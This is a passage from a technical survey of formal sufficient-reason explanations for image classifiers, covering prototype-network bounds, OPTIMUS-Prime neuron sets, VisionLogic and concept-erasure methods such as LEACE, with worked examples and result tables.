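Here f computes the patch vectors and κ is the predicted class.

In the lion-or-tiger example, someone had to choose the range for each free concept. In a prototype network, the known facts can limit the remaining activations. Soria and colleagues derive these limits in three ways.

The top-k method uses only the order of the activations. It fixes the k highest and lets each of the others take any value from zero to the lowest fixed one. To test a rival class, it sets each free activation to the value that most favors the rival. This is the highest allowed value if the activation's weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and the lowest otherwise. If the predicted class still scores at least as high, no allowed values can make the rival score higher. The explanation is valid if this holds for every rival class, which takes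 199 checks for a bird image.

For the first penguin, fixing only the royal beak leaves the other activations free between 0 and 8. In the worst case, the two emperor prototypes and the black back are at 8 and the royal crest is at 0, so the emperor wins by 216 to 120. If we also fix the second-highest activation, the emperor neck patch at 3, none of the other three can exceed 3. The royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two facts guarantee the prediction.

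The second fact is evidence for the wrong bird, but it belongs in the explanation because it rules out a stronger match with the emperor's neck patch and, given the order, a strong match with the emperor's beak. If the order were unknown and every free activation could be as high as 8, the guarantee would require three facts.

The other two methods use geometry. Their facts are distances between single patches and single prototypes, and the distances between the prototypes themselves are already known. By the triangle inequality, if a patch z lies at a known distance from prototype p, its distance from another prototype q must satisfy

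|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

With several known distances, the method keeps the tightest limits. These turn into limits on similarity, because similarity falls as distance grows.

The enclosing-sphere method combines the known distances before it computes any limits. If a patch lies at distance r₁ from one prototype and r₂ from another, it must be where two spheres around those prototypes intersect. The smallest sphere that encloses the intersection has its centre on the line through the two prototypes, and its radius is

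r = (2/d) · √(s(s − d)(s − r₁)(s − r₂)), with s = (d + r₁ + r₂)/2

where d is the distance between the prototypes. A third known distance gives another sphere to intersect with this one, and the radius never grows.

In this invented example, a patch is at distance 1.0 from each of two prototypes, A and B, which are 1.6 apart. The enclosing sphere is centred halfway between A and B and has a radius of 0.6. Prototype C is 1.7 from both A and B. Prototype D is on the line through A and B, 2.8 from A and 1.2 from B. The table shows the limits each method places on the patch's distance from C and D, and the highest similarity those limits allow.

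| Prototype | Distance, triangle inequality | Highest similarity | Distance, enclosing sphere | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 to 2.7 | 1.11 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.27 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.41 |

The sphere gives tighter limits for C and the triangle inequality gives tighter ones for D, so neither method is always better.

### Adding facts, then removing them

The top-k search adds activations from highest to lowest until no other class can outscore the predicted one. Because the order is fixed, the result is the shortest explanation of this kind.

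The geometric methods need two passes. The forward pass adds one patch–prototype pair at a time, normally the closest pair not yet included, and recomputes the limits until the prediction is guaranteed. The backward pass then removes each pair in turn and puts it back if the prediction could change without it. It needs to test each pair only once, because a pair that is necessary in a larger set remains necessary when the set shrinks. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the explanation's length, and the search needs no external solver.

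However, the check can reject a set of facts even when every picture that matches them gets the same prediction, because the limits still allow combinations of activations that no picture could produce. The search can therefore keep facts that a minimal explanation would not require.

### How many facts a prediction takes

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. In the table below, the top-k columns count activations, where an activation is a prototype's best match anywhere in the picture. The triangle columns count pairs, and each pair describes only one patch.

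| Dataset | Patches | Prototypes | Top-k, all | Top-k, correct | Top-k, wrong | Triangle, correct | Triangle, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 16 | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Pets | 49 | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
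| Cars | 49 | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,634 |
| Birds (CUB) | 49 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

Each picture in the two CIFAR datasets has a single patch, so a pair is the same as an activation and the columns are directly comparable. For the other datasets, Soria and colleagues multiply the top-k figures by the number of patches, because an activation limits the similarity of every patch, not just one. This turns 239 activations for birds into about 11,700, but a person reading the explanation would still see 239 numbers. The samples also differ, since the triangle figures outside CIFAR-10 come from only five pictures per class.

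Explaining wrong predictions took more facts than explaining correct ones on every dataset where the model made errors. For birds and pets, it took all 98,000 pairs of prototypes and patches (2,000 prototypes times 49 patches). Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could warn that the model is uncertain. That seems plausible, because few activations can be left free when the predicted class has a narrow lead. But the lead itself might be as good a warning, and computing it requires no search.

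Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations, which show ten prototypes, were misleading for these networks, because the average top-k explanation has more than ten activations on every dataset except MNIST. But an average above ten doesn't show that nearly every explanation has more than ten. The average for correctly classified cars was 12.3, so ten activations may have been enough for many of them.

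The evidence on birds is more direct. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reports that ten activations were never enough to settle a prediction by a bird network with 68% accuracy. It took 427 on average, 306 for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones. With only ten fixed, the cautious check always found a combination of activations that would change the prediction, but it did not require a real photograph with those activations. The second penguin is also only a list of numbers. A ten-prototype explanation would mislead someone in practice only if a real picture matched it and belonged to another class.

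### Is it the network or the bounds?

The workshop paper concedes that it would be dishonest to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable. It suggests that the network may be the cause, because training can leave the prototypes of different classes poorly separated. The later paper calls the large size of the explanations a finding about prototype networks, not a limitation of the method.

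The networks are probably partly responsible. Suppose the head still has its initial weights. If the ten most activated prototypes are the predicted species' own ten, they guarantee the prediction, because no prototype of another species can have a higher activation than any of them. So if ten activations are not enough, some prototypes of other species must have matched the picture better than some of the predicted species' own, and no choice of bounds can change that. The weights are later adjusted, so the argument is approximate, but it should still hold for most pictures.

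The explanation can grow beyond ten activations because the top-k method has to rule out even birds that may not exist. Suppose the woodpecker's head and wing prototypes had the two highest activations, and each prototype counted only towards its own species, with a weight of 1. These two activations would guarantee the woodpecker 10.9 points. But the method would still allow the woodpecker's other eight prototypes to have no activation while each of a rival's ten had up to 4.392, giving the rival up to 43.9 points. The method would have to keep adding activations until it had ruled out this case.

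On CIFAR-10, the average explanation for a correct prediction by the same network had 36.9 facts with the top-k method, 8.9 with enclosing spheres and 6.6 with the triangle inequality. Most of the top-k explanation's length therefore came from its loose bounds. Soria and colleagues also had to widen some of the geometric limits because of rounding errors in software libraries, which may have lengthened the explanations that used them.

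### Other prototype networks

The 2025 geometric methods apply only to networks that use Euclidean distance, and many newer designs don't. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) explains that points in high-dimensional spaces all tend to be far apart, which makes Euclidean distances less informative. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) compared Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and found that cosine similarity tended to give higher accuracy on all six backbones tested.

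Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method to four other kinds of network:

- TesNet uses cosine similarity. Angles obey a triangle inequality of their own, so both geometric methods still work if caps on the surface of a sphere replace the enclosing spheres.
- Gaussian networks give each prototype its own width. The method converts similarities into ordinary distances, computes the limits and converts them back.
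- PIP-Net makes each patch's similarities to all prototypes add up to 1. If the known ones add up to 0.9, no other can exceed 0.1.
- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest, so the method computes limits for both.

PIP-Net's head also has no negative weights and many zeros, which allows another method. The method first fixes the activation of every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly. It then adds whichever activation most lowers the strongest rival class's maximum score, and repeats this until no rival can outscore the predicted class.

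The top-k method works for all five designs, so it offers the clearest comparison between networks. These are the results for birds:

| Network | Accuracy | Activations in the average explanation | Share of the network's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | about 16% |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 2.3% |

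With the same method and similar accuracy, the averages range from 314 down to 18, so the design of the network matters. TesNet was the most accurate and needed fewer than a fifth as many activations as ProtoPNet. PIP-Net's zeros probably shorten its explanations, because a prototype with no weight for either of two classes can't affect the choice between them. ProtoPool's explanations are short because it has only about 220 prototypes, even though an explanation uses almost a third of them.

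PIP-Net's advantage is smaller on other datasets. Its top-k explanations averaged 135 activations on flowers and 131 on pets. On pets, the method that exploits the zeros reduced this to 30, again for the same network. The choice of geometric method can matter even more, as these average numbers of pairs show:

| Network and dataset | Triangle inequality | Enclosing spheres or caps |
|---|---|---|
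| ProtoPNet, flowers | 5,273 | 675 |
| ProtoPNet, pets | 7,869 | 733 |
| TesNet, flowers | 10,438 | 187 |
| Gaussian, flowers | 1,022 | 931 |

Spheres did far better than triangles for these ProtoPNets, although triangles did better on CIFAR-10. The published sizes are therefore upper limits on the number of facts needed. A search could apply both methods and keep the tighter bound for each prototype.

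Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible facts that an explanation uses. This corrects for networks with more prototypes, but it also makes long explanations look short when a picture has many patches. On flowers, PIP-Net's explanations based on similarities that add up to 1 had 250 pairs, 0.2% of those available. The method that uses the zeros needed 103 activations, a larger share at 13.5% of the prototypes, but fewer items for a person to read.

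Tighter bounds can also take much longer to compute. For ProtoPNet on birds, the top-k method took about one second per picture and enclosing spheres took 2,447 seconds on average. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, both geometric methods ran out of time on birds, so it is unknown whether they would have shortened those explanations.

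## Sets of neurons that guarantee the prediction: OPTIMUS-Prime

Few image classifiers contain prototypes, but most end in a linear head, and guarantees about a linear head are easy to check. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses this to find minimal sufficient reasons, called prime implicants, among the neurons of a network's last hidden layer. It counts every neuron as a concept, even if no one can name it.

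### The cost of exact reasons over pixels

The same question is much harder to answer for pixels, because the whole network lies between them and the output. To confirm that a set of pixels is a sufficient reason, one has to rule out every setting of the other pixels that could change the prediction. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives these results:

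| Task | One linear layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. For a co-NP-complete problem, a single counterexample is enough to reject a set, but every known method of confirming a set can take exponential time. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since even a correct guess at the smallest set would have to be confirmed.

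Finding a minimal reason, rather than the smallest one, takes only one check per feature. The usual procedure removes features one at a time, which works because fixing more features can never break a guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers a weaker guarantee, where the prediction only has to stay the same with some probability, such as 80%, when the free features take random values. This allows shorter reasons, but fixing another feature can now lower that probability.

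Suppose a network predicts "lion" if two features both have the value 1 or if neither does, and each feature has ten equally likely values. In the picture, both are 1. If both are fixed at 1, the prediction is certain. If only one is fixed, the network still predicts "lion" only if the other is also 1, which has probability 0.1. If neither is fixed, the probability of "lion" is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. The empty set therefore meets the 80% threshold, but the removal procedure never reaches it, because removing either feature first lowers the probability to 0.1.

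Bassan and colleagues prove that finding even a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for neural networks when the random values come from a dataset. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a reason whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest. Sets that only have to preserve predictions on average over all inputs are easier to find, but they describe the model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

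Practical methods keep the full guarantee but limit how much each pixel can change. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains the predictions of a network with about 230,000 units on handwritten digits. Each pixel outside the explanation could change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. On average, an explanation took about four hours to compute and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verification program ran out of time on all 452, so some may have been unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues call one such explanation too large to be meaningful.

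*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by freeing many pixels at once. Two pixels may be harmless individually but change the prediction together, so the method uses linear bounds on the network's output to limit how much each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival class. It frees pixels for as long as their total possible reduction stays below that lead for every rival. For a small convolutional network and pixel changes of at most 0.05, this reduced the average reason for a digit from 160 pixels to 114, and the time from 57 seconds to 34. For one traffic-sign network, the reasons became slightly longer, but the time fell from 56 seconds to 9. Even 114 scattered pixels are hard to read, and like a heat map, they don't show which property of the picture mattered.

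### The worst-case margin of a linear head

In OPTIMUS-Prime, the part of the network under analysis is already linear, so it needs no approximate bounds. Suppose the last hidden layer has activations x_q between 0 and 1 and the network predicts class c. Its lead over a rival class k is

f_c(x) − f_k(x) = δₖ + Σ_q x_q Δ_qk

Here Δ_qk is neuron q's weight for c minus its weight for k, and δₖ is the difference between the two classes' constants.

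Now fix only the neurons in a set S at their present values x*_q. A free neuron with a positive Δ does the most damage at 0, where it contributes nothing. One with a negative Δ does the most damage at 1, where it contributes Δ. The worst-case margin is therefore

Γₖ(S) = δₖ + Σ_{q in S} x*_q Δ_qk + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_qk)

S is a sufficient reason exactly when Γₖ(S) is above zero for every rival k. Unlike the limits used for prototype networks, this test never rejects a valid set, as long as every combination of activations between 0 and 1 counts as possible.

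Freeing neuron q lowers the margin by

g_qk = x*_q Δ_qk − min(0, Δ_qk)

The loss is x*_q Δ_qk if Δ_qk is positive and (1 − x*_q)·|Δ_qk| if Δ_qk is negative, so the loss is never negative. The search starts with every neuron fixed and frees a neuron if all the margins stay above zero. One pass in a fixed order is enough, as it was for prototype networks.

When the search can free no more neurons, the remaining set S is minimal. For each neuron q in S, some rival k has Γₖ(S without q) ≤ 0. Any smaller set T inside S leaves out at least one neuron q. Compared with S without q, T can only free more neurons, not fewer, and freeing neurons cannot raise the margin. So Γₖ(T) ≤ 0, and T is not a sufficient reason. The formal definition in *OPTIMUS-Prime* requires only one neuron in S to be necessary, but the proof shows that all of them are.

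### How the order of removal changes the answer

This invented network has four neurons, three classes and no constants.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Weight for bird | Loss against dog | Loss against bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Whiskers | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Fur | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Feathers | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |

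The scores are 7.7 for cat, 5.0 for dog and 0.6 for bird, so cat leads dog by 2.7 and bird by 7.1. The last two columns show how much each lead shrinks when the neuron is free.

If the search goes down the table, it frees the ears first, which leaves leads of 0.3 over dog and 3.9 over bird. The whiskers must stay fixed, since freeing them would reduce the lead over dog by 1.2. Freeing the fur leaves leads of 0.2 and 1.2. The feathers must stay fixed because freeing them could let bird win. The reason is therefore {whiskers, feathers}, where "feathers" means that the feather neuron stays at 0.1.

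If the search goes up the table, it frees the feathers first, which leaves 2.7 and 1.7. Freeing any of the other neurons would use up more than the 1.7 left against bird, so the reason is {ears, whiskers, fur}. Both reasons are minimal, but one has two neurons and the other three.

Hoarau and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the order. LowGain adds up each neuron's losses against all rivals and tries the smallest totals first. At each step, MaxMin chooses, of the neurons it could free, the one that leaves the smallest lead as large as possible. Here both rules free the fur and then the whiskers, which gives a third minimal reason, {ears, feathers}.

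With two classes, freeing the neurons with the smallest losses first always gives the smallest reason. With more classes, freeing a neuron can cause a small loss against one rival and a large loss against another, as freeing the feathers does here. Finding the smallest reason is then a knapsack problem with several weight limits, which Boumazouza and colleagues note is NP-hard. So a linear head makes it easy to find a minimal reason, but not necessarily the smallest one.

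### Projecting the neurons onto the picture

To display a reason, Hoarau and colleagues compute a heat map for each chosen neuron. They use either Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares activations with those for a baseline picture, here a black one. They then add up the maps, using the predicted class's weights:

value of pixel i = Σ_{q in S} w_qc · A_iq

A_iq is pixel i's attribution for the activation of neuron q, and w_qc is that neuron's weight for the predicted class c.

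This sum can hide part of the reason. In the example, the feathers have zero weight for cat, so the maps for {ears, feathers} and {ears} are identical. But the ears alone are not a sufficient reason, because bird could still outscore cat by 2.8. The map omits the feathers because it shows only evidence for cat, while the guarantee also depends on the lack of evidence for bird.

Keeping the highlighted pixels unchanged also does not guarantee the prediction. The guarantee requires the chosen neurons to keep their activations, which can change when other parts of the picture change. Hoarau and colleagues show example maps, along with maps of what the unnecessary neurons respond to, but do not test whether the maps help people.

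### 354 of 512 neurons

The researchers tested the method on a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of cats, dogs and birds. Its last convolutional layer ends in a sigmoid, which maps every output to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging each channel over the picture gives 512 activations. After training the network, they replaced its two final layers with a new linear head, so the explanations describe the new classifier, not the original one.

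| Removal rule | Neurons in the average reason | Share of the layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 353.8 | 69% | 331 ms |
| LowGain | 372.0 | 73% | 6.2 ms |
| Original order | 434.4 | 85% | 5.0 ms |

The search is fast and its guarantee is exact, but a reason with 354 parts is too long to be readable. Smaller reasons may exist, since a better order alone removed 80 neurons and none of these rules is certain to find the smallest reason. More classes would probably make the reasons longer. On artificial data with 64 features, MaxMin needed an average of 46 features for four classes and 54 for twelve.

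The sets are likely long because the evidence is spread over many neurons. Loose bounds could partly explain the length for prototype networks, but they cannot here. Suppose the predicted class leads by 5 but would trail by 20 if every neuron were free. Freeing all the neurons then reduces the lead by 25, but the prediction is guaranteed only if the freed neurons reduce it by less than 5. If every neuron reduced the lead by a similar amount, about four fifths of them would have to stay fixed.

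The allowed range probably makes the reasons longer. Each activation is an average over 196 positions, so it could reach 1 only if the sigmoid output 1 at every position. Hoarau and colleagues also observed that several neurons can represent the same concept. Such neurons would normally rise and fall together, but the worst case allows one to be at 0 and another at 1. Realistic limits could shorten the reasons considerably. In the invented example, if the feathers activation could never exceed 0.5, freeing it would reduce the lead of "cat" over "bird" by at most 2.4, and the ears alone would guarantee "cat".

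However, the method needs limits on neurons' activations, and most modern networks use activation functions with no upper bound, such as ReLU. If a neuron raises any rival class's score relative to the predicted class's, leaving it free would let its activation grow until the rival won, so every such neuron would have to be part of the reason. A sigmoid solves this, but Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge that using one may be impractical. They do not report their classifier's accuracy, so the sigmoid's effect on it is unknown. They suggest estimating limits from sampled data instead, which would weaken the guarantee to a statistical one.

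Even a much shorter list would be hard to understand if its neurons had no names. Hoarau and colleagues deliberately leave this problem to the user and suggest combining their method with methods that separate concepts. A network's design may shorten reasons more than a better search can, judging by PIP-Net, the prototype network that needed only 18 activations on average for birds.

### Training a network to give short reasons

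Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, change the training so that the network produces its own reasons. They work with input features, such as pixels or words, and not with concepts. Besides its prediction, the network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. A second pass keeps these features and replaces the others. Training then minimises

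prediction error + λ · (disagreement between the two passes) + ξ · (sum of the feature scores)

A larger ξ gives shorter reasons that are less often sufficient. In the table, "still sufficient" is the share of test inputs whose prediction stayed the same after the replacement. The last column compares accuracy with that of a normally trained network.

| Data | What happens to the other features | Features kept | Still sufficient | Change in accuracy (points) |
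|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | An attack changes them slightly | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| MNIST | They take random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | They turn black | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | An attack changes them slightly | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | An attack changes them slightly | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | A mask token replaces them | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
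| Film reviews | Random words replace them | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |

The reasons take well under a second to compute, whereas three post-hoc methods needed two to four and a half minutes per ImageNet picture. But training only makes the reasons likely to be sufficient. On ImageNet, almost one in five failed. An attack that finds no counterexample also doesn't prove that none exists.

Some of the reasons are also less informative than their size suggests. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.12, so the rest of the digit remained visible. If no change of that size alters the prediction, even the empty set is a sufficient reason. The 1.42% for MNIST is about 11 pixels, but this doesn't mean that 11 pixels identify a digit. When the other pixels were turned black instead, the reasons contained nearly a quarter of the pixels.

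### VisionLogic: a handful of neurons

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also explains predictions by neurons in the last hidden layer, but it sets the unused neurons to zero instead of considering every possible value. For each picture, it ranks the neurons by how much they contribute to the predicted class's score. It starts from the constants alone and adds the neurons' contributions to all the class scores, one neuron at a time, until the predicted class has the highest score.

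In the cat example, the ears neuron comes first. With only that neuron, the scores are 3.2 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for bird, so the procedure stops there. But if the feathers neuron rose to 1, bird would have the highest score, 6.

| Network | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Median number selected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 4 |
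| Swin-T | 768 | 7 |

These ImageNet classifiers have 1,000 classes, yet their reasons are far shorter than those for three classes in OPTIMUS-Prime. Much of the difference must come from the weaker requirement that each reason hold for only one setting of the other neurons. The selected set also may not be minimal, since the ranking doesn't account for how much each neuron contributes to rival classes. The method leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or require an upper limit on the activations.

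To compare pictures, Geng and colleagues turn each neuron into a yes-or-no predicate for each class. For a neuron with positive activations, the predicate is true at or above a threshold, which is the lowest activation at which the procedure selected that neuron in correctly classified training pictures of the class. A neuron can pass its threshold without being selected. In ViT-B/16, a median of seven predicates were true per picture, but the procedure selected only three neurons.

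To link each predicate to part of the picture, Geng and colleagues then draw boxes around the areas that a heat map highlights for the neuron, blur them and check whether the predicate becomes false. If it stays true, they extend the search to areas that the heat map highlights less strongly. Blurring made 274 of 276 predicates false in ViT-B/16 and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50.

The test confirms that something in the boxes supports the neuron's activation, but it can be imprecise. The boxes that passed covered a median of 46% of the picture for ResNet-50, and randomly placed boxes of about the same size as the guided ones also passed for 81% of its predicates. Boxes pass if blurring them pushes the activation below its threshold, even if the prediction doesn't change. People then have to name the concept by looking for patterns across pictures, and some predicates cover several concepts, such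 as one in ResNet-50 that responded to both fox ears and church tops.

Geng and colleagues also had 465 participants predict the network's output on new pictures, as in the test used for CRAFT. Compared with people who saw no explanations, those who saw VisionLogic's were 25% more accurate on huskies and wolves, 10% more accurate on otters and beavers, and 2% less accurate on two kinds of fox. CRAFT's explanations made people 11% less accurate on huskies and wolves, although they had helped most on that task in Fel and colleagues' own study. Geng and colleagues used adapted datasets and showed both methods' explanations as boxes, so the difference may partly reflect how they presented CRAFT's concepts.

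## Erasing named concepts to find minimal reasons

The average OPTIMUS-Prime reason contains 354 neurons, none of which has a name. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead look for minimal reasons made of concepts named by ordinary words. Their method erases concepts from a picture's activations and checks whether the network still predicts the same class. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive set is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

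Earlier work on concept erasure mostly removed one concept at a time, which misses cases where several concepts can each support a prediction. In the lion-or-tiger example, erasing only the mane, the fur or the grass doesn't change the prediction from lion, so testing one concept at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

### From words to directions

Canizales and colleagues start from about 13,000 common words in photo captions. They keep those that also appear in a core list from WordNet, a lexical database, and drop near-synonyms and words too similar to the class names. This leaves 1,500 words, from which they select the words with the strongest responses to the pictures: 150 for CLIP, 200 for a VGG19 network and 300 for a ResNet18.

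A longer list of words captures more of what the network uses but takes longer to search. To choose the length, the researchers erased the whole list and counted how many predictions changed. For CLIP, erasing 150 words changed at least 75% of predictions with each of three erasure methods. In many of the remaining pictures, the residual alone preserved the prediction.

Each word's concept vector is the average of the CLIP text encoder's outputs for dozens of captions such as "a photo of a taxi". CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space, so the method subtracts the average picture vector from the picture vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors. The strength of a word in a picture is the cosine similarity between the resulting word and picture vectors. A strength of zero means the picture is about average for that word, not that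 the concept is absent. Erasing a word with negative strength therefore raises its strength.

When the classifier is a different network, its activations have to pass through CLIP's space:

1. Run the picture through the network up to the last hidden layer.
2. Convert the activations z into a CLIP vector with a linear map, Wz + d. The researchers fit W and d to make the result as close as possible to CLIP's own vectors for the training pictures.
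3. Erase words from that vector.
4. Convert it back with a second linear map and apply the network's head.

### Three ways to erase a word

Ideally, erasing a word would set its strength to zero and leave everything else unchanged. This is rarely possible because the concept vectors overlap, and each of the three methods makes a different compromise.

**Ortho**, which Canizales and colleagues introduce, finds the vector r closest to the original z that has the required match with every word. If the columns of C are the concept vectors, and t lists the required dot products (zero for erased words and the original values for the others), the problem is to minimise ‖r − z‖² subject to Cᵀr = t. The solution is

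r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t)

where ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works when some concept vectors are combinations of others.

For example, let mane be (1, 0), grass (0.6, 0.8) and the picture's vector (1, 0.5), so that its dot product with each word is 1. Subtracting the grass component gives (0.4, −0.3), which also reduces mane to 0.4. Ortho gives (1, −0.75), which keeps mane at 1 and sets grass to 0, but it moves the vector by 1.25 instead of 1. If the two words had a similarity of 0.9, the most that the vocabulary allows, Ortho would have to move the vector by 2.3. Ortho therefore keeps the dot products with the other words unchanged but can produce activations unlike those of any real picture.

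**SpLiCE** comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. It rewrites a CLIP vector as a combination of a few words, with no negative coefficients, by minimising

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The second term penalises large coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. To erase a word, the method sets its coefficient to zero and rebuilds the vector from the rest. When Bhalla and colleagues erased "glasses" and "eyewear" from the vectors of portraits, accuracy fell from 88% to 69% at detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% at classifying gender.

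Even before it erases anything, SpLiCE discards whatever its few words don't capture. Bhalla and colleagues typically described each picture with 5 to 20 words from a vocabulary of 15,000. The vectors rebuilt from these words classified pictures well, but they were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. The loss was worse for VGG19, where SpLiCE often changed the prediction before any words were erased, so Canizales and colleagues did not use it for that network.

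**LEACE** learns what to erase from examples with and without the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier cannot achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when the examples with and without the concept have the same average activation. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

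Here μ is the average activation and W is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the direction associated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Suppose half of all pictures show grass, and a mane appears in three quarters of the pictures with grass but a quarter of those without.

| Picture | (mane, grass) before | After erasing grass |
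|---|---|---|
| Mane and grass | (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.5) |
| Grass only | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Mane only | (1, 0) | (1.25, 0.5) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) |

The grass activation is now 0.5, its average, in every picture. Mane activations have changed too, because manes and grass tend to occur together. The pictures with and without grass both average (0.5, 0.5), but a non-linear classifier could still tell them apart, since only pictures with grass have a mane activation of 0.75 or −0.25. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. Here, a random picture with grass has a higher mane activation than a random one without it 56% of the time.

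The erasure method can affect how important a concept appears to be. The LEACE researchers erased information about parts of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method, SAL. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. The researchers think SAL raised the loss more because it also damages other useful features.

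### A shorter reason with a weaker guarantee

In the lion photograph, grass alone was not a sufficient reason, because stripes could rise to 1 and change the prediction to tiger. If the method sets every other concept to zero instead, only grass and the constant remain. The margin is then 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the prediction is still lion and {grass} is a sufficient reason. {fur} is also a sufficient reason, with a margin of 0.3.

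These reasons are shorter because their guarantee covers fewer cases. The set {grass} guarantees the prediction for only one setting of the other concepts, while {grass, no stripes} guarantees it for every setting between 0 and 1. Bassan, Eliav and Gur call a set with the weaker guarantee a baseline sufficient reason. VisionLogic's short lists of neurons relied on a similar test.

Canizales and colleagues' formal definition is stricter than this test because it requires the prediction to hold whichever combination of the other words the method erases. With a vocabulary of 300 words and a reason of ten, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check. The researchers therefore assume that the head is monotonic, which means that restoring an erased word never changes the prediction away from the original class. If the prediction holds with all the other words erased, it then holds for every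 other combination, since each can be reached by restoring words one at a time. This means a single pass through the head, with all the other words erased, is enough to check a reason.

The assumption can fail when a picture contains evidence against the predicted class. Suppose that the lion has faint stripes, with an activation of 0.2. The full margin is still 4.0, but keeping only grass and stripes gives 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.4, which means tiger. The minimal reasons now depend on the guarantee:

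| What may happen to the other concepts | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| Each takes any value from 0 to 1 | {mane}, {fur, grass, stripes at 0.2} |
| The method erases any combination of them | {mane}, {fur, grass} |
| The method erases all of them | {mane}, {fur}, {grass} |

The one-pass test gives the last row. It matches the middle row only if the head is monotonic.

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on the 50 most common reasons for each of several groups of pictures. They restored up to ten random words, one at a time, and checked the prediction after each. The prediction stayed the same in 99.1% of checks for lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, 72.2% for cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, and only 52.5% for rivers that ResNet18 mistook for annual crops.

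The researchers argue that the results support the reasons in a probabilistic sense, like the weaker guarantee that Bassan and colleagues studied. But the test averages over many reasons, so it doesn't establish a probability for any one of them. An average of 52.5% is also far from what most people would call "sufficient".

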